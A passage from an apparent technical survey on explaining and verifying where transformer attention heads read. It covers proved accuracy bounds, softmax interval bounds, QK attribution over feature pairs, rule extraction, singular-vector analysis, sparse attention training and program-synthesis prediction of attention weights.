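If the largest number appears more than once, its positions together get more than this. If the other three numbers are three steps lower instead of one, the largest number's weight rises to 0.93. At a threshold of 0.5, the may-read set therefore contains all four positions when positions are identified by number, but when they are identified by role, the must-read set contains the position of the largest number whenever that number is unique. This is an estimate, since 1.236 is an average and a proof would need the actual scores.

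A head can read mostly from the right position and the model can still give the wrong answer. On average, the OV circuit raises the token it copies about 21.7 points above the others. If two neighboring numbers received attention weights of 0.53 and 0.47, the larger number would lead by only about 1.5 points in the output. The final token also affects the output directly, bypassing the head, through weights that average about 2.5 in size. Gross and colleagues had to bound this contribution too in order to prove how often the model answers correctly.

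They wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, rank-one approximation of the QK matrix | 2²² | 0.675 |

Brute force runs all 16.8 million sequences and finds the exact accuracy. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different tokens: the largest, the final one and one other. For the sequence 50, 12, 31, 40, it checks cases such as 50, 12, 12, 40 and 50, 31, 31, 40. The head averages what it reads, so a mixture of 12 and 31 cannot cause an error if neither number does so alone. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the proof takes about four million times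 fewer operations.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking combinations of three tokens by bounding parts of the model separately and assuming the worst case for each. This can combine one part's worst case for one token with another part's worst case for a different token. To reduce this mismatch, when a part depended mostly on a token it shared with another part, Gross and colleagues moved its average for that token into the other part and bounded only the remainder separately. Without this step, the proved accuracy fell from 0.702 to 0.349. The models' actual accuracy did not change, so the whole drop came from the looser bound.

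### How unexplained errors compound

The QK matrix is a product of several matrices, and the rank-one approximation works well when applied to the product. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately. Each approximation left only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

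For example, if 32 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.6, but a proof that can't rely on the signs has to allow for 3.2. The matrices in these models are 32 numbers wide, and each multiplication adds another sum of this kind. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why errors mostly cancel. If so, worst-case proofs will remain weak even where people understand the main mechanism well. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting estimates of typical behavior instead, which would give up soundness much as BDA did for programs.

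Their results do show that a better explanation yields a better guarantee. Among sub-cubic proofs that use the rank-one approximation, the proved accuracy was generally higher for models whose QK matrices were closer to rank one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the same test to compare explanations of networks that had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did. But people had to write these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

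### From score intervals to attention weights

Verification tools usually begin with something less detailed than an explanation: an interval for each score. Suppose a head can read from three positions whose scores lie in [4,6], [1,3] and [0,2]. The first position's weight is smallest when its own score is as low as possible and the others are as high as possible:

`e^4 / (e^4 + e^3 + e^2) = 0.665`

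Its weight is largest with scores of 6, 1 and 0, which give 0.991. The same calculation provides bounds for the other positions.

| Position | Score interval | Weight if scores vary independently | Weight if all share one shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [4,6] | 0.665 to 0.991 | 0.936 |
| 2 | [1,3] | 0.007 to 0.265 | 0.047 |
| 3 | [0,2] | 0.002 to 0.114 | 0.017 |

The last column covers the case where the scores always move together, as 4 + t, 1 + t and 0 + t for some t between 0 and 2. The shift t cancels in the softmax, so the weights never change. With a threshold of 0.1, the may-read set contains all three positions under the independent intervals, but only the first under the shared shift.

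Shared shifts occur in real models. GPT-2 adds a constant vector to every key, which shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, the dot product of the query with that vector. An analysis that bounds each score separately treats this shift as uncertainty about where the head reads, although the shift has no effect on the weights. Directly bounding the differences between scores removes this false uncertainty, much as the affine relation between eax and ecx did in the array program.

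In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) derived the tightest bounds on a head's output that follow from the intervals alone. Suppose the values at the three positions are 10, 20 and 30. Multiplying each value by its largest possible weight and adding the results gives an upper bound of 18.6, but those weights add up to 1.37, and attention weights must add up to 1. Rezazadeh and Davoodi proved that one can find the true maximum by sorting the positions by value and checking only the cases where some number of the highest-valued positions have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest.

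| Positions at their highest score | Scores | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 12.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 14.2 |
| All | 6, 3, 2 | 10.8 |

The maximum is therefore 14.2. With n positions there are only n + 1 cases to check, instead of all 2ⁿ combinations of high and low scores. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no sound method that uses only the intervals and the values can give a tighter bound. If the scores in the example share one shift, the output is always 10.8, but no method can deduce that from the intervals.

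They tested the method on small image classifiers that use attention to combine image patches. For a 16-patch model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, a standard verifier called CROWN could guarantee the answer for 20.3 percent of correctly classified images when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. With the exact softmax bound, this rose to 77.8 percent. For a model that distinguishes all ten digits, the same change raised the figure only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. Much of the remaining looseness came from the score intervals and other parts of the network, which the exact softmax bound cannot fix.

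### Exact bounds in the first layer

Independent intervals lose no precision when the scores are independent, as they are in the first layer once the reading token is fixed. The score at each earlier position then depends only on that position's own token and location, and any token can appear in any position. A position receives its largest possible weight when it holds the token with the highest score there and each of the other earlier positions holds the token with the lowest. Repeating this calculation for every reading token covers all inputs of a given length.

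Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves a more general version for the head's output, where the values also depend on the tokens. If each position has a list of possible tokens, an algorithm can find the worst case efficiently despite the enormous number of combinations. For GPT-2's first layer, with the whole vocabulary as the list, the algorithm has to work with every pair of tokens for each pair of positions. This takes a lot of arithmetic, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the text.

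For heads that match content, the exact answer may still be of little practical use. GPT-2's first-layer head that links "tarian" to "Liber" can read from "Liber" at many different positions, so even an exact may-read set will be large. A guarantee about the position that holds "Liber" is more informative, but it has to cover strange texts as well as ordinary ones. Suppose "Liber" outscores every other token by at least 5. In a 500-token text where every other token scores exactly 5 lower, its weight would be only 0.23. The model for finding the largest number avoided this problem because no token in its input had more than three rivals.

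Excluding such texts from the input set would require an exact description of ordinary English that a proof could use, and nobody has one. Rules that predict where a head reads on typical text work without this description, so they offer no guarantees.

### Queries and keys that vary together

After the first layer, the query and the keys can all depend on the same earlier tokens. Ataei shows that this makes exact bounds hard to compute even for a single head with two tokens. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can quickly find the head's largest possible output for many kinds of input region. If the query and a key can each vary within a box, meaning a separate interval for each number in the vector, the problem is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from multiplying queries by keys, since softmax is easy to handle once the scores have known intervals.

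Verifiers often replace such products with linear bounds, which are easier to carry through later layers. Let q be an entry of the query between 1 and 3, and k an entry of the key between 2 and 4. Two valid upper bounds on q × k are

`4q + k − 4` and `2q + 3k − 6`

If q is 1 and k is 4, the product is 4, the first bound is 4, and the second is 8. If q is 3 and k is 2, the product is 6, the first bound is 10, and the second is 6. Using the smaller bound everywhere would be tighter, but the minimum isn't linear, and following both choices through every product would soon create too many combinations.

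Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published an influential verification method in 2020 that always used the first kind of bound. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Zhao instead use a weighted mixture of the two bounds for each product. Any mixture is a valid upper bound, so they can adjust the weights with the same gradient methods that train networks until the final guarantee is strong enough. Their tool, BuFFeT, can gain precision without multiplying the number of cases.

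Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with the 2020 method on 1,400 tasks, using ten text classifiers with one to six layers. In each task, the vector for one word could vary within some distance, and the test measured the largest distance at which each method could guarantee that the classification stayed the same. The two methods performed similarly on one-layer models, but BuFFeT guaranteed distances up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models. Small improvements in the bounds on each product matter more in deeper models because imprecise bounds in one layer widen the intervals in the next.

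Ataei's own method also tracks how scores and values change together. If a change to a token raises its score but lowers the value the head reads from it, separate bounds combine the highest score with the highest value, even though no input produces both. On GPT-2 small, tracking this relationship typically gave output bounds four to twenty times tighter than CROWN's, but it was slow. When the query could vary, one calculation for one head took a median of 22 seconds with five visible positions and 382 seconds with 13.

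Even so, the attention weights were hard to bound tightly. Ataei let every vector a head reads, including the one for the query, move by a small percentage of its length, and computed guaranteed intervals for the weights. At 0.1 percent, the widest interval in a typical case allowed a weight to change by a factor of about 1.3. At 1 percent, the factor was about 14. The score intervals guaranteed that one position would outscore all the others in only 2 of 6,480 cases, which were spread over all 144 heads and several sizes of movement. These intervals may be wider than the true ranges, so the result shows that the method could rarely rule out such variation, not that the heads actually vary this much.

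### Guarantees near one input

Ataei's experiments move vectors only a short distance from those of one actual text, and the other verification studies likewise keep their pixel or word changes close to one actual input. These studies therefore provide little evidence about what a head does on a different text, but they can test whether an observation made on one input depends on that input's exact details.

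*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests published claims about attention heads by letting every number in every token's vector change by up to a fixed amount and checking whether the position with the most attention stays the same. The method represents the possible vectors as polynomials in shared variables, which preserves connections between queries and keys that separate intervals would lose. It then bounds the difference between two positions' scores directly. If the top position's score stays above every other position's, it also keeps the largest attention weight.

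The table shows how often the method certified a stable leader. The last column gives the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample. No correct method could certify a larger share.

| Model and layer | Largest change to each number | Certified stable | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
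| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

In GPT-2's first layer, the method comes close to the limit. The gap grows with model size. GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, took about 45 minutes per input. Certification after the first layer also relies on a sampled error estimate multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample to their certificates, but these results are not proof because sampling could miss a rare large error.

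The first-layer results, which don't need that estimate, distinguished two heads that an earlier study of GPT-2 small had given the same label. The study had classed heads 1 and 10 as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. With changes of up to 0.0005, the method certified head 10's read in every sentence and head 1's in only one. With changes of up to 0.002, it certified neither head's read in any sentence.

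A stable read is not necessarily useful. In a tiny induction model with two heads, the head with the more stable attention contributed less, because the task required attention to follow the repeated token as it moved. Over 20 training runs, removing the head that was more stable according to the certificates left the model with 84.5 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5 percent when the head was chosen using a standard sensitivity measure.

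These regions are also very small. According to Zhang and colleagues, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token. Each region therefore contains one real text, and no text produces the region's other vectors at the input. Covering all texts this way would require at least one region per text, so the original counting problem remains.

Regions that contain several real texts are harder to certify. Zhang and colleagues built such regions from sets of five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. In BERT-tiny, both first-layer heads had passed every test in the small regions. But in the larger ones, the method certified the leading position for only 43 to 57 percent of reads in one head and 0 to 57 percent in the other, depending on the set.

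Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, allowed each word to vary among its synonyms. With five choices for each of 20 words, a single region could include about 95 trillion sentences. They studied the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in GPT-2's residual stream, from which later heads compute their queries and keys. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features at layer 6 were guaranteed to remain among the strongest. Verifiers could not yet track the effect of the synonyms through the whole model, so even this guarantee covers a region they built from the altered sentences' vectors at that layer.

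Better verifiers may not raise that number much. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases, so some of the features probably change, and no sound method could prove that those features stay the same.

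## Predicting and explaining reads from pairs of features

Sound verifiers can prove little about heads beyond the first few layers, so most researchers working on larger models give up guarantees. They look for the properties of two positions that make a head at one read from the other, and much of their work starts from the same algebra.

### Splitting a score into pairs

A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at a position as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Each feature has a direction and a strength. The bias is the same vector at every position, and the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

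`residual stream = sum of (strength × direction) + bias + error`

Attention scores are bilinear, so substituting this sum for both residual streams splits the score into one term for every combination of parts. Leaving out the division by √d, this gives

`score = sum over i and j of a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + bias terms + error terms`

Feature i at the reading position has strength a_i and direction f_i, and feature j at the position being read has strength c_j and direction g_j. Kamath and colleagues expand the attention score into terms for pairs of these features and call this expansion QK attribution. They calculate the terms for a given read and list them by size.

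One of their prompts mentions visits to Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sue". Suppose a head at the second "Mary" reads from "Sue", and two features are active at each position. The numbers below are invented. Each cell is the product of the two features' strengths, shown in brackets, and a number calculated from the weights.

| At the second "Mary" | At "Sue": "comes after Mary" (1.5) | At "Sue": "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
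|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 2.0 = 6 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

The four pairs contribute 9.4 in total. If the bias terms contribute 0.8 and the error terms −0.2, the score is 10. Two matches account for almost all of the score, one on the word "Mary" and one on aunts and uncles.

The number calculated from the weights is the same for every text, so an analyst can work it out without running the model. The strengths come from running the model on a particular text. QK attribution is therefore partly static and partly dynamic. It can explain an observed read, but predicting a read on a new text also requires predicting which features will be active.

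### What the pairs leave out

Whether a head reads from a position depends on how that position's score compares with the scores at all the other positions, because the softmax weighs them against each other. Suppose the text also mentions an Aunt Jane, and "Jane" has the aunt-or-uncle feature at the same strength as "Sue" but does not come after "Mary". With the same bias and error terms, Jane's score is 0.4 + 3 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 4. Sue's score is 6 higher, which gives her more than 99 percent of the weight that the two names share. The match on aunts and uncles adds 3 to both scores, so it helps explain why the head read from an aunt's name but not why it read from Sue rather than Jane. Kamath and colleagues can calculate all the terms at every position, including the negative terms, but they had to inspect them by hand to find which ones kept a head from reading elsewhere.

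With rotary encoding, the number for each pair of features also depends on the distance between the positions. A pair that matches strongly ten tokens apart may match weakly a thousand tokens apart. The basic expansion doesn't account for this, although Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to models with rotary encoding.

The error terms are part of the score but have no description. If they are small at every position, an explanation can safely leave them out. If they differ between positions by more than the leading pairs do, the named features may not have decided the read.

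### Explaining one read at a time

Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation of the Aunt Sally prompt by reducing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the heads that contributed most to the link between the two positions. They left the values unchanged, so "Sally" could still be copied. After this change, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

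The experiment required changing 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops reading from "Sally", a later head starts to. When they held the attention weights of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads. An explanation of one head's read can therefore be correct without predicting what happens to the answer when that head fails.

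Induction also needs an earlier head that copies "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Researchers usually call this a previous-token head, a name that suggests it reads by location. But in this prompt, the attention scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key, active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The head could therefore have found "Aunt" by its content. Reading by location and reading by content give the same result here because the title comes directly before the name, but they would give different results for "Aunt dear Sally". Kamath and colleagues did not measure the effect of position, which presumably matters when a text contains several titles and names.

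In the real Aunt Mary Sue prompt, "Mary" matched "token after Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. The cross terms were weak, as in the invented table. The query's bias also matched general name features in the key, so these heads somewhat favor names regardless of which features are active in the query. A one-phrase description of the read would miss at least two of these three matches.

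The method is most informative when a model chooses among similar options. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Earlier tracing had shown only that the answer "B" drew on the "B" in the list. QK attribution showed that the heads responsible matched a "correct answer" feature in the keys. Part of the match came from the query's bias, so the heads always favor correct answers, and features for a multiple-choice context strengthened this preference. Kamath and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the "correct answer" feature at option B and adding it at A or C, and the effect on the model's answer supported it.

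The explanation goes back only one step and does not establish how the model first marks 1945 as correct. Features for the end of World War II, in the question and at "1945", seem to contribute, but error terms hid the inputs from other positions, and the researchers could not trace the mechanism further.

In another case, the answer depended partly on which heads read from a position. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers yes. One group of heads at "yellow" reads from "banana" because the colors match. If the question has "red" instead, a different group reads from "banana" because the colors conflict. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, which suggests that they compare properties more generally, although Kamath and colleagues do not know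 which properties they can compare.

### Rules for many prompts

A list of terms for one prompt is like a debugger's record of one run. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn pairs of features into rules that hold across prompts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, then looked for rules that predict when each output feature becomes active.

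A rule combines two numbers calculated from the weights. The attention score measures how strongly a query feature matches a key feature, and the value score measures how much reading that key feature promotes the output feature. Together they give three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Example | When the output feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | a Canadian city ... "speaks" → "English" | the earlier feature and the current one both occur |
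| Absence | "Montreal" ... "speaks" does not lead to "English" | a competing earlier feature is missing |
| Counting | "games" appears several times | one feature occurs often enough, or more often than another |

The input features come from an autoencoder with 24,576 features, so each head has about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores, then the 100 query features that best matched each key feature. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring each pair's influence on a small set of training texts.

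For each head, they tested rules for 100 randomly chosen output features. A skip-gram rule predicted that a feature would be active if any of its pairs occurred in the text. According to the main text, the test set contained the 100 passages that activated the feature most and 100 random passages that did not activate it, half of them reserved for evaluation. The appendix instead gives 150 of each, split three ways.

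Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict. Choosing pairs by their influence on training texts gave higher recall with fewer pairs, but lower precision. Friedman and colleagues conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. Features in later layers needed more pairs and still scored worse, as one would expect if their inputs depend on longer patterns that earlier heads have assembled.

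Some first-layer rules are very simple. For example, one output feature is active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier, and a single pair of features explains most of its behavior. However, the test does not show that such a rule identifies the right read. Random passages rarely end at "then", so a rule that predicted an activation at every "then" would probably do almost as well. A harder test would include passages that contain "then" without "If". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their negative examples rarely resemble the positive ones, which inflates the scores of overly broad rules. They also assigned a precision of 1 to rules that never predicted an activation.

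Absence rules come from competition in the softmax. One feature normally activates at the end of a web address, when "com" matches an earlier "://". The key for "twitter" matches "com" better than "://" does, with an attention score of 0.097 against 0.079, but its value score is slightly negative. If "twitter" is in the address, it draws attention weight away from "://" and weakens the output feature. Examples that activate the feature would not reveal this rule, because they don't contain "twitter".

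Friedman and colleagues call a feature like "twitter" a distractor, and their paper gives several figures for how common distractors are. The abstract reports absence rules for over a fourth of first-layer features, and the introduction reports a distractor for over a third. The results section reports one for the majority of skip-gram features, and the appendix shows that distractors become more common in higher layers. These counts come from the weights, so they include distractors that seldom appear in practice. Between 5 and 25 percent of texts that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. Adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text weakened the output feature further with each copy, which confirms that the competition has an effect.

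Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also worked from the weights of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored every pair of features for each head in the next layer, then applied a softmax as if each key feature occupied its own position. They classed a query feature as a specialist if its ten best matches received more than 95 percent of this simulated attention weight.

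They then removed specialists from texts that strongly activated them. This changed the head's attention far more than removing another feature of the same size that was active at the same position, with typical ratios from 43 to 2,161 across layers and models. The weights therefore identify features that affect a head's reads. But the test measured how much the attention changed, not whether it had gone to the predicted key features. In a real text, most of the key features in the simulated competition are absent, and many of the rest can be active at a single position.

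### Directions that a head compares

Friedman and colleagues needed shortcuts because the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Jermyn and colleagues proposed learning separate features for a head's queries and keys, and letting each query feature match only one key feature, which would leave one term per matched pair. They considered how attention patterns form to be the core remaining problem in understanding attention, but presented their proposal as work in progress.

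Lee and colleagues compare keys that match a query in one respect with keys that do not, instead of using autoencoders. Suppose a prompt lists fruits, animals and vehicles and then asks for the fruits. The method multiplies every entry of the final token's query by every entry of a fruit's key, which gives a square table of products, and averages these tables over many fruits and prompts. It does the same for items that are not fruits and subtracts the second average from the first. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, and the resulting table, called a contrastive covariance, shows how the head recognizes fruit.

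Singular value decomposition then breaks the difference into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. Lee and colleagues first checked the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data with known features. It recovered the correct number of directions unless the features needed more dimensions than the head had and therefore had to share them.

Some attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B pick out items of a requested category. In these heads, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) needed only one direction. Lee and colleagues tested the five directions on 1,000 prompts by swapping the parts of two keys that lie along them, for example a fruit's and an animal's. Much of the attention moved to the other item, while swapping along five random directions had much less effect. Some attention stayed on the original item,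 so the heads also use information that these directions do not capture.

Lee and colleagues also studied heads that find which box contains an object. These heads used two or three dimensions for the order in which the objects appeared and nine or ten for the object's identity. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to the wrong box. The researchers found the order directions using prompts that always asked about the same object, then tested those directions with other objects. This is good evidence that the directions represent order in general, at least within prompts of this form. The method's main limitation is that someone must decide which features to look for before building the comparison.

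Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, apply the same decomposition directly to a head's weights. It rewrites the score as

`score = sum over m of s_m (x_qᵀ u_m) (v_mᵀ x_k)`

Each pair of the head's singular vectors consists of a direction u_m for the reading position and a direction v_m for the position read, and s_m is the strength of their connection. In GPT-2 small, the sum has at most 64 terms per head, compared with hundreds of millions of feature pairs.

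Any matrix has singular vectors, so they need not mean anything. Franco and colleagues investigated when singular vectors coincide with features. They trained a small network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that had to attend when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's strongest pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features. They proved that the alignment is exact in a simplified setting with one relevant pair, if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Features in real models are not spread evenly, but when the researchers made the small network's features almost as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average similarity was still above 0.75, where 1 means perfect alignment.

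Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends because of a few features, a few singular vectors should account for its preference. They measured this preference as the score at the chosen position minus the average score at the others, so the explanation includes some of the competition between positions in the softmax. In the Aunt Mary Sue example, with Jane as the only alternative, this subtraction would remove the shared match on aunts and leave the match on "Mary".

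The experiments used sentences in which a model must pick the right one of two names, and covered heads that earlier work had linked to this task. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one to four pairs of singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full preference, and in GPT-2 the number was also small for most heads. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this concentration in a few pairs, so it is not just a result of a few connections being much stronger than the rest. Some of the largest contributions came from the weakest connections, which an analyst would discard by simplifying the matrix to its strongest ones.

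The small count can understate how many terms are large, because it includes only as many as are needed to reach the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, −2 and −2, the total is 4 and the count is one, even though the other three terms are also large. The singular vectors are also unlabeled. They show which parts of two residual streams produced an observed score, but predicting a read on new text requires knowing what kind of text activates those parts.

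### The same heads on other text

An explanation that fits one task may describe only part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows a head's reads across a large and varied set of texts alongside its QK attributions. They used it on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some they had already studied on narrower tasks.

One early head had seemed to measure line width by reading from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also linked the pieces of long words and the two parts of years. For example, the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head reads from "776" to "1". These three behaviors covered most of the examples, and the head's queries and keys formed a separate cluster for each.

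The year behavior shows how an explanation can account for every observed read and still make wrong predictions. QK attribution paired "the current token is 1" with features for the three-digit endings, which was consistent with a rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that neither the examples nor the attributions had revealed.

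A head that selects multiple-choice answers has a more general role. The texts on which it was most active contained no multiple-choice questions. It also helped classify sentiment and follow dialogue, with a different set of features active for each task. In every case examined, the head matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use it. Luger and colleagues think this may be one general behavior, but their description is too vague to test against every example.

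Prediction was more successful for a third head, which attends from a place to something that does not belong with it. The test used 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were all in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's position attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights account for this pattern. Before the head's query and key matrices are applied, the vectors for a country and its own cities have a cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Afterwards, the similarity is −0.47, compared with about zero for cities in other countries.

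The rule worked less well on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. When 51 other African countries were substituted instead, the median weight was 0.27. The head was still responding to a mismatch between places, but the word "a" alone wouldn't have been enough to predict the read. Other examples didn't clearly fit the rule.

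### Training a model to read less

Another approach changes the model so that there is less to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every possible read. The query and key determine the probability that the gate opens, and a closed gate sets that position's contribution to exactly zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error close to a target. If the error rises above the target, training gives more weight to accuracy.

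Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Original prediction loss | Target loss | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The GPT-2 experiments used texts of 64 tokens, so an average head made fewer than ten reads per text. Most positions read nothing through a given head, which ordinary softmax attention does not allow. The gates also remove the need for a threshold when defining a read set, because each position either contributes or does not.

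The remaining reads are much easier to trace. On a task that required copying a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90 percent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across several tasks, circuits contained 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When Draye and colleagues traced links between features, they needed an average of 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs to explain 90 percent of a link.

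In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the influence from "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. In the sparse model, features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys, while features for bracketed words shaped the queries. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar French prompt in Claude, although the "opposite" features there were in the query. The two models may therefore split this information differently between queries and keys.

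The method explains the retrained sparse model, which may have learned different reads than the original model did. It is most useful if people intend to deploy the sparse model. Even then, someone has to explain what opens each gate, and a short list of reads on one text does not predict the list for another.

### Predicting reads on unseen text

None of these studies measures how often its features predict where a head will read in new, ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues predict a head's output, Lee and colleagues move attention within prompts of a known form, and the 98 percent result comes from sentences written to test one rule. The most direct test so far uses programs instead of features. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model summaries of a head's attention weights and asked it to write a Python program that predicts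 those weights from the text alone. The researchers produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

Hayes and colleagues scored each program on held-out stories written in simple language. The score divides the overlap between the predicted and actual weights by their combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.7 means the program put about 82 percent of the attention weight in the right place. They chose the best program in the collection for each head, and the average scores in the main text are 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The averages in the appendix are lower, at 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama.

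Attention sinks inflate these numbers. If a head always puts 80 percent of its weight on the first token, a program that ignores the text and always predicts the first token will score 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Many of the best programs mainly predicted the first token. For 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads, a program written for a different head scored higher than the one written for that head. Programs averaged only 0.46 on the heads they were written for.

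Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with the programs in place of the heads' own attention weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity by an average of 16 percent in the best case. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, replacing heads did less damage than deleting them, so the programs captured something useful. In TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, probably because the best-predicted heads were mostly sinks the model could do without. On question-answering tests, the two had nearly the same effect in GPT-2 until about half the heads had been deleted or replaced. Good performance after replacing many heads is therefore weak evidence that the programs predict important reads.

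A convincing test of feature pairs would fix the features, the rules and the attention threshold before anyone looked at the test texts. The method would then predict which positions a head reads from in each new text, and the test would count both missed and false reads. The test would exclude the first token, or at least compare the results with a program that always predicts it. It would also score predictions made from the text alone separately from those that use feature strengths measured by running the model on that text, because those strengths already reflect all the earlier reads.

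The texts should include a broad sample of ordinary writing and pairs that differ in one condition of the rule, such as the years 1986 and 1987 or a web address with and without "twitter". Finally, the researchers could take texts on which deleting the head changes the answer, replace the head's attention weights with the predicted ones, and compare the damage with that from deletion.

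## Tracing information across positions when the route depends on the input

Predicting where a head will read on new text is difficult, but many researchers want to know how a model produced one particular answer. To find out, they can run the model on that prompt and record every attention weight instead of predicting the reads.

### Known routes for one prompt

A static analysis of a binary links a store to a load if their possible addresses overlap, so large address sets create many false dependences. A recorded transformer run avoids this uncertainty because its attention weights specify every route between positions. On a 20-token prompt, each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads computes 210 attention weights, since every position can read from itself and from earlier ones. The total is 30,240 weights, which a computer can easily store. The routes may differ on the next prompt, because changing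 one name can change any weight computed at that name or after it.

### Freezing the attention weights

Researchers can also simplify the mathematics by freezing the attention weights at their recorded values, as Elhage and colleagues imagined doing. Doubling a feature then doubles how much of it each head copies.

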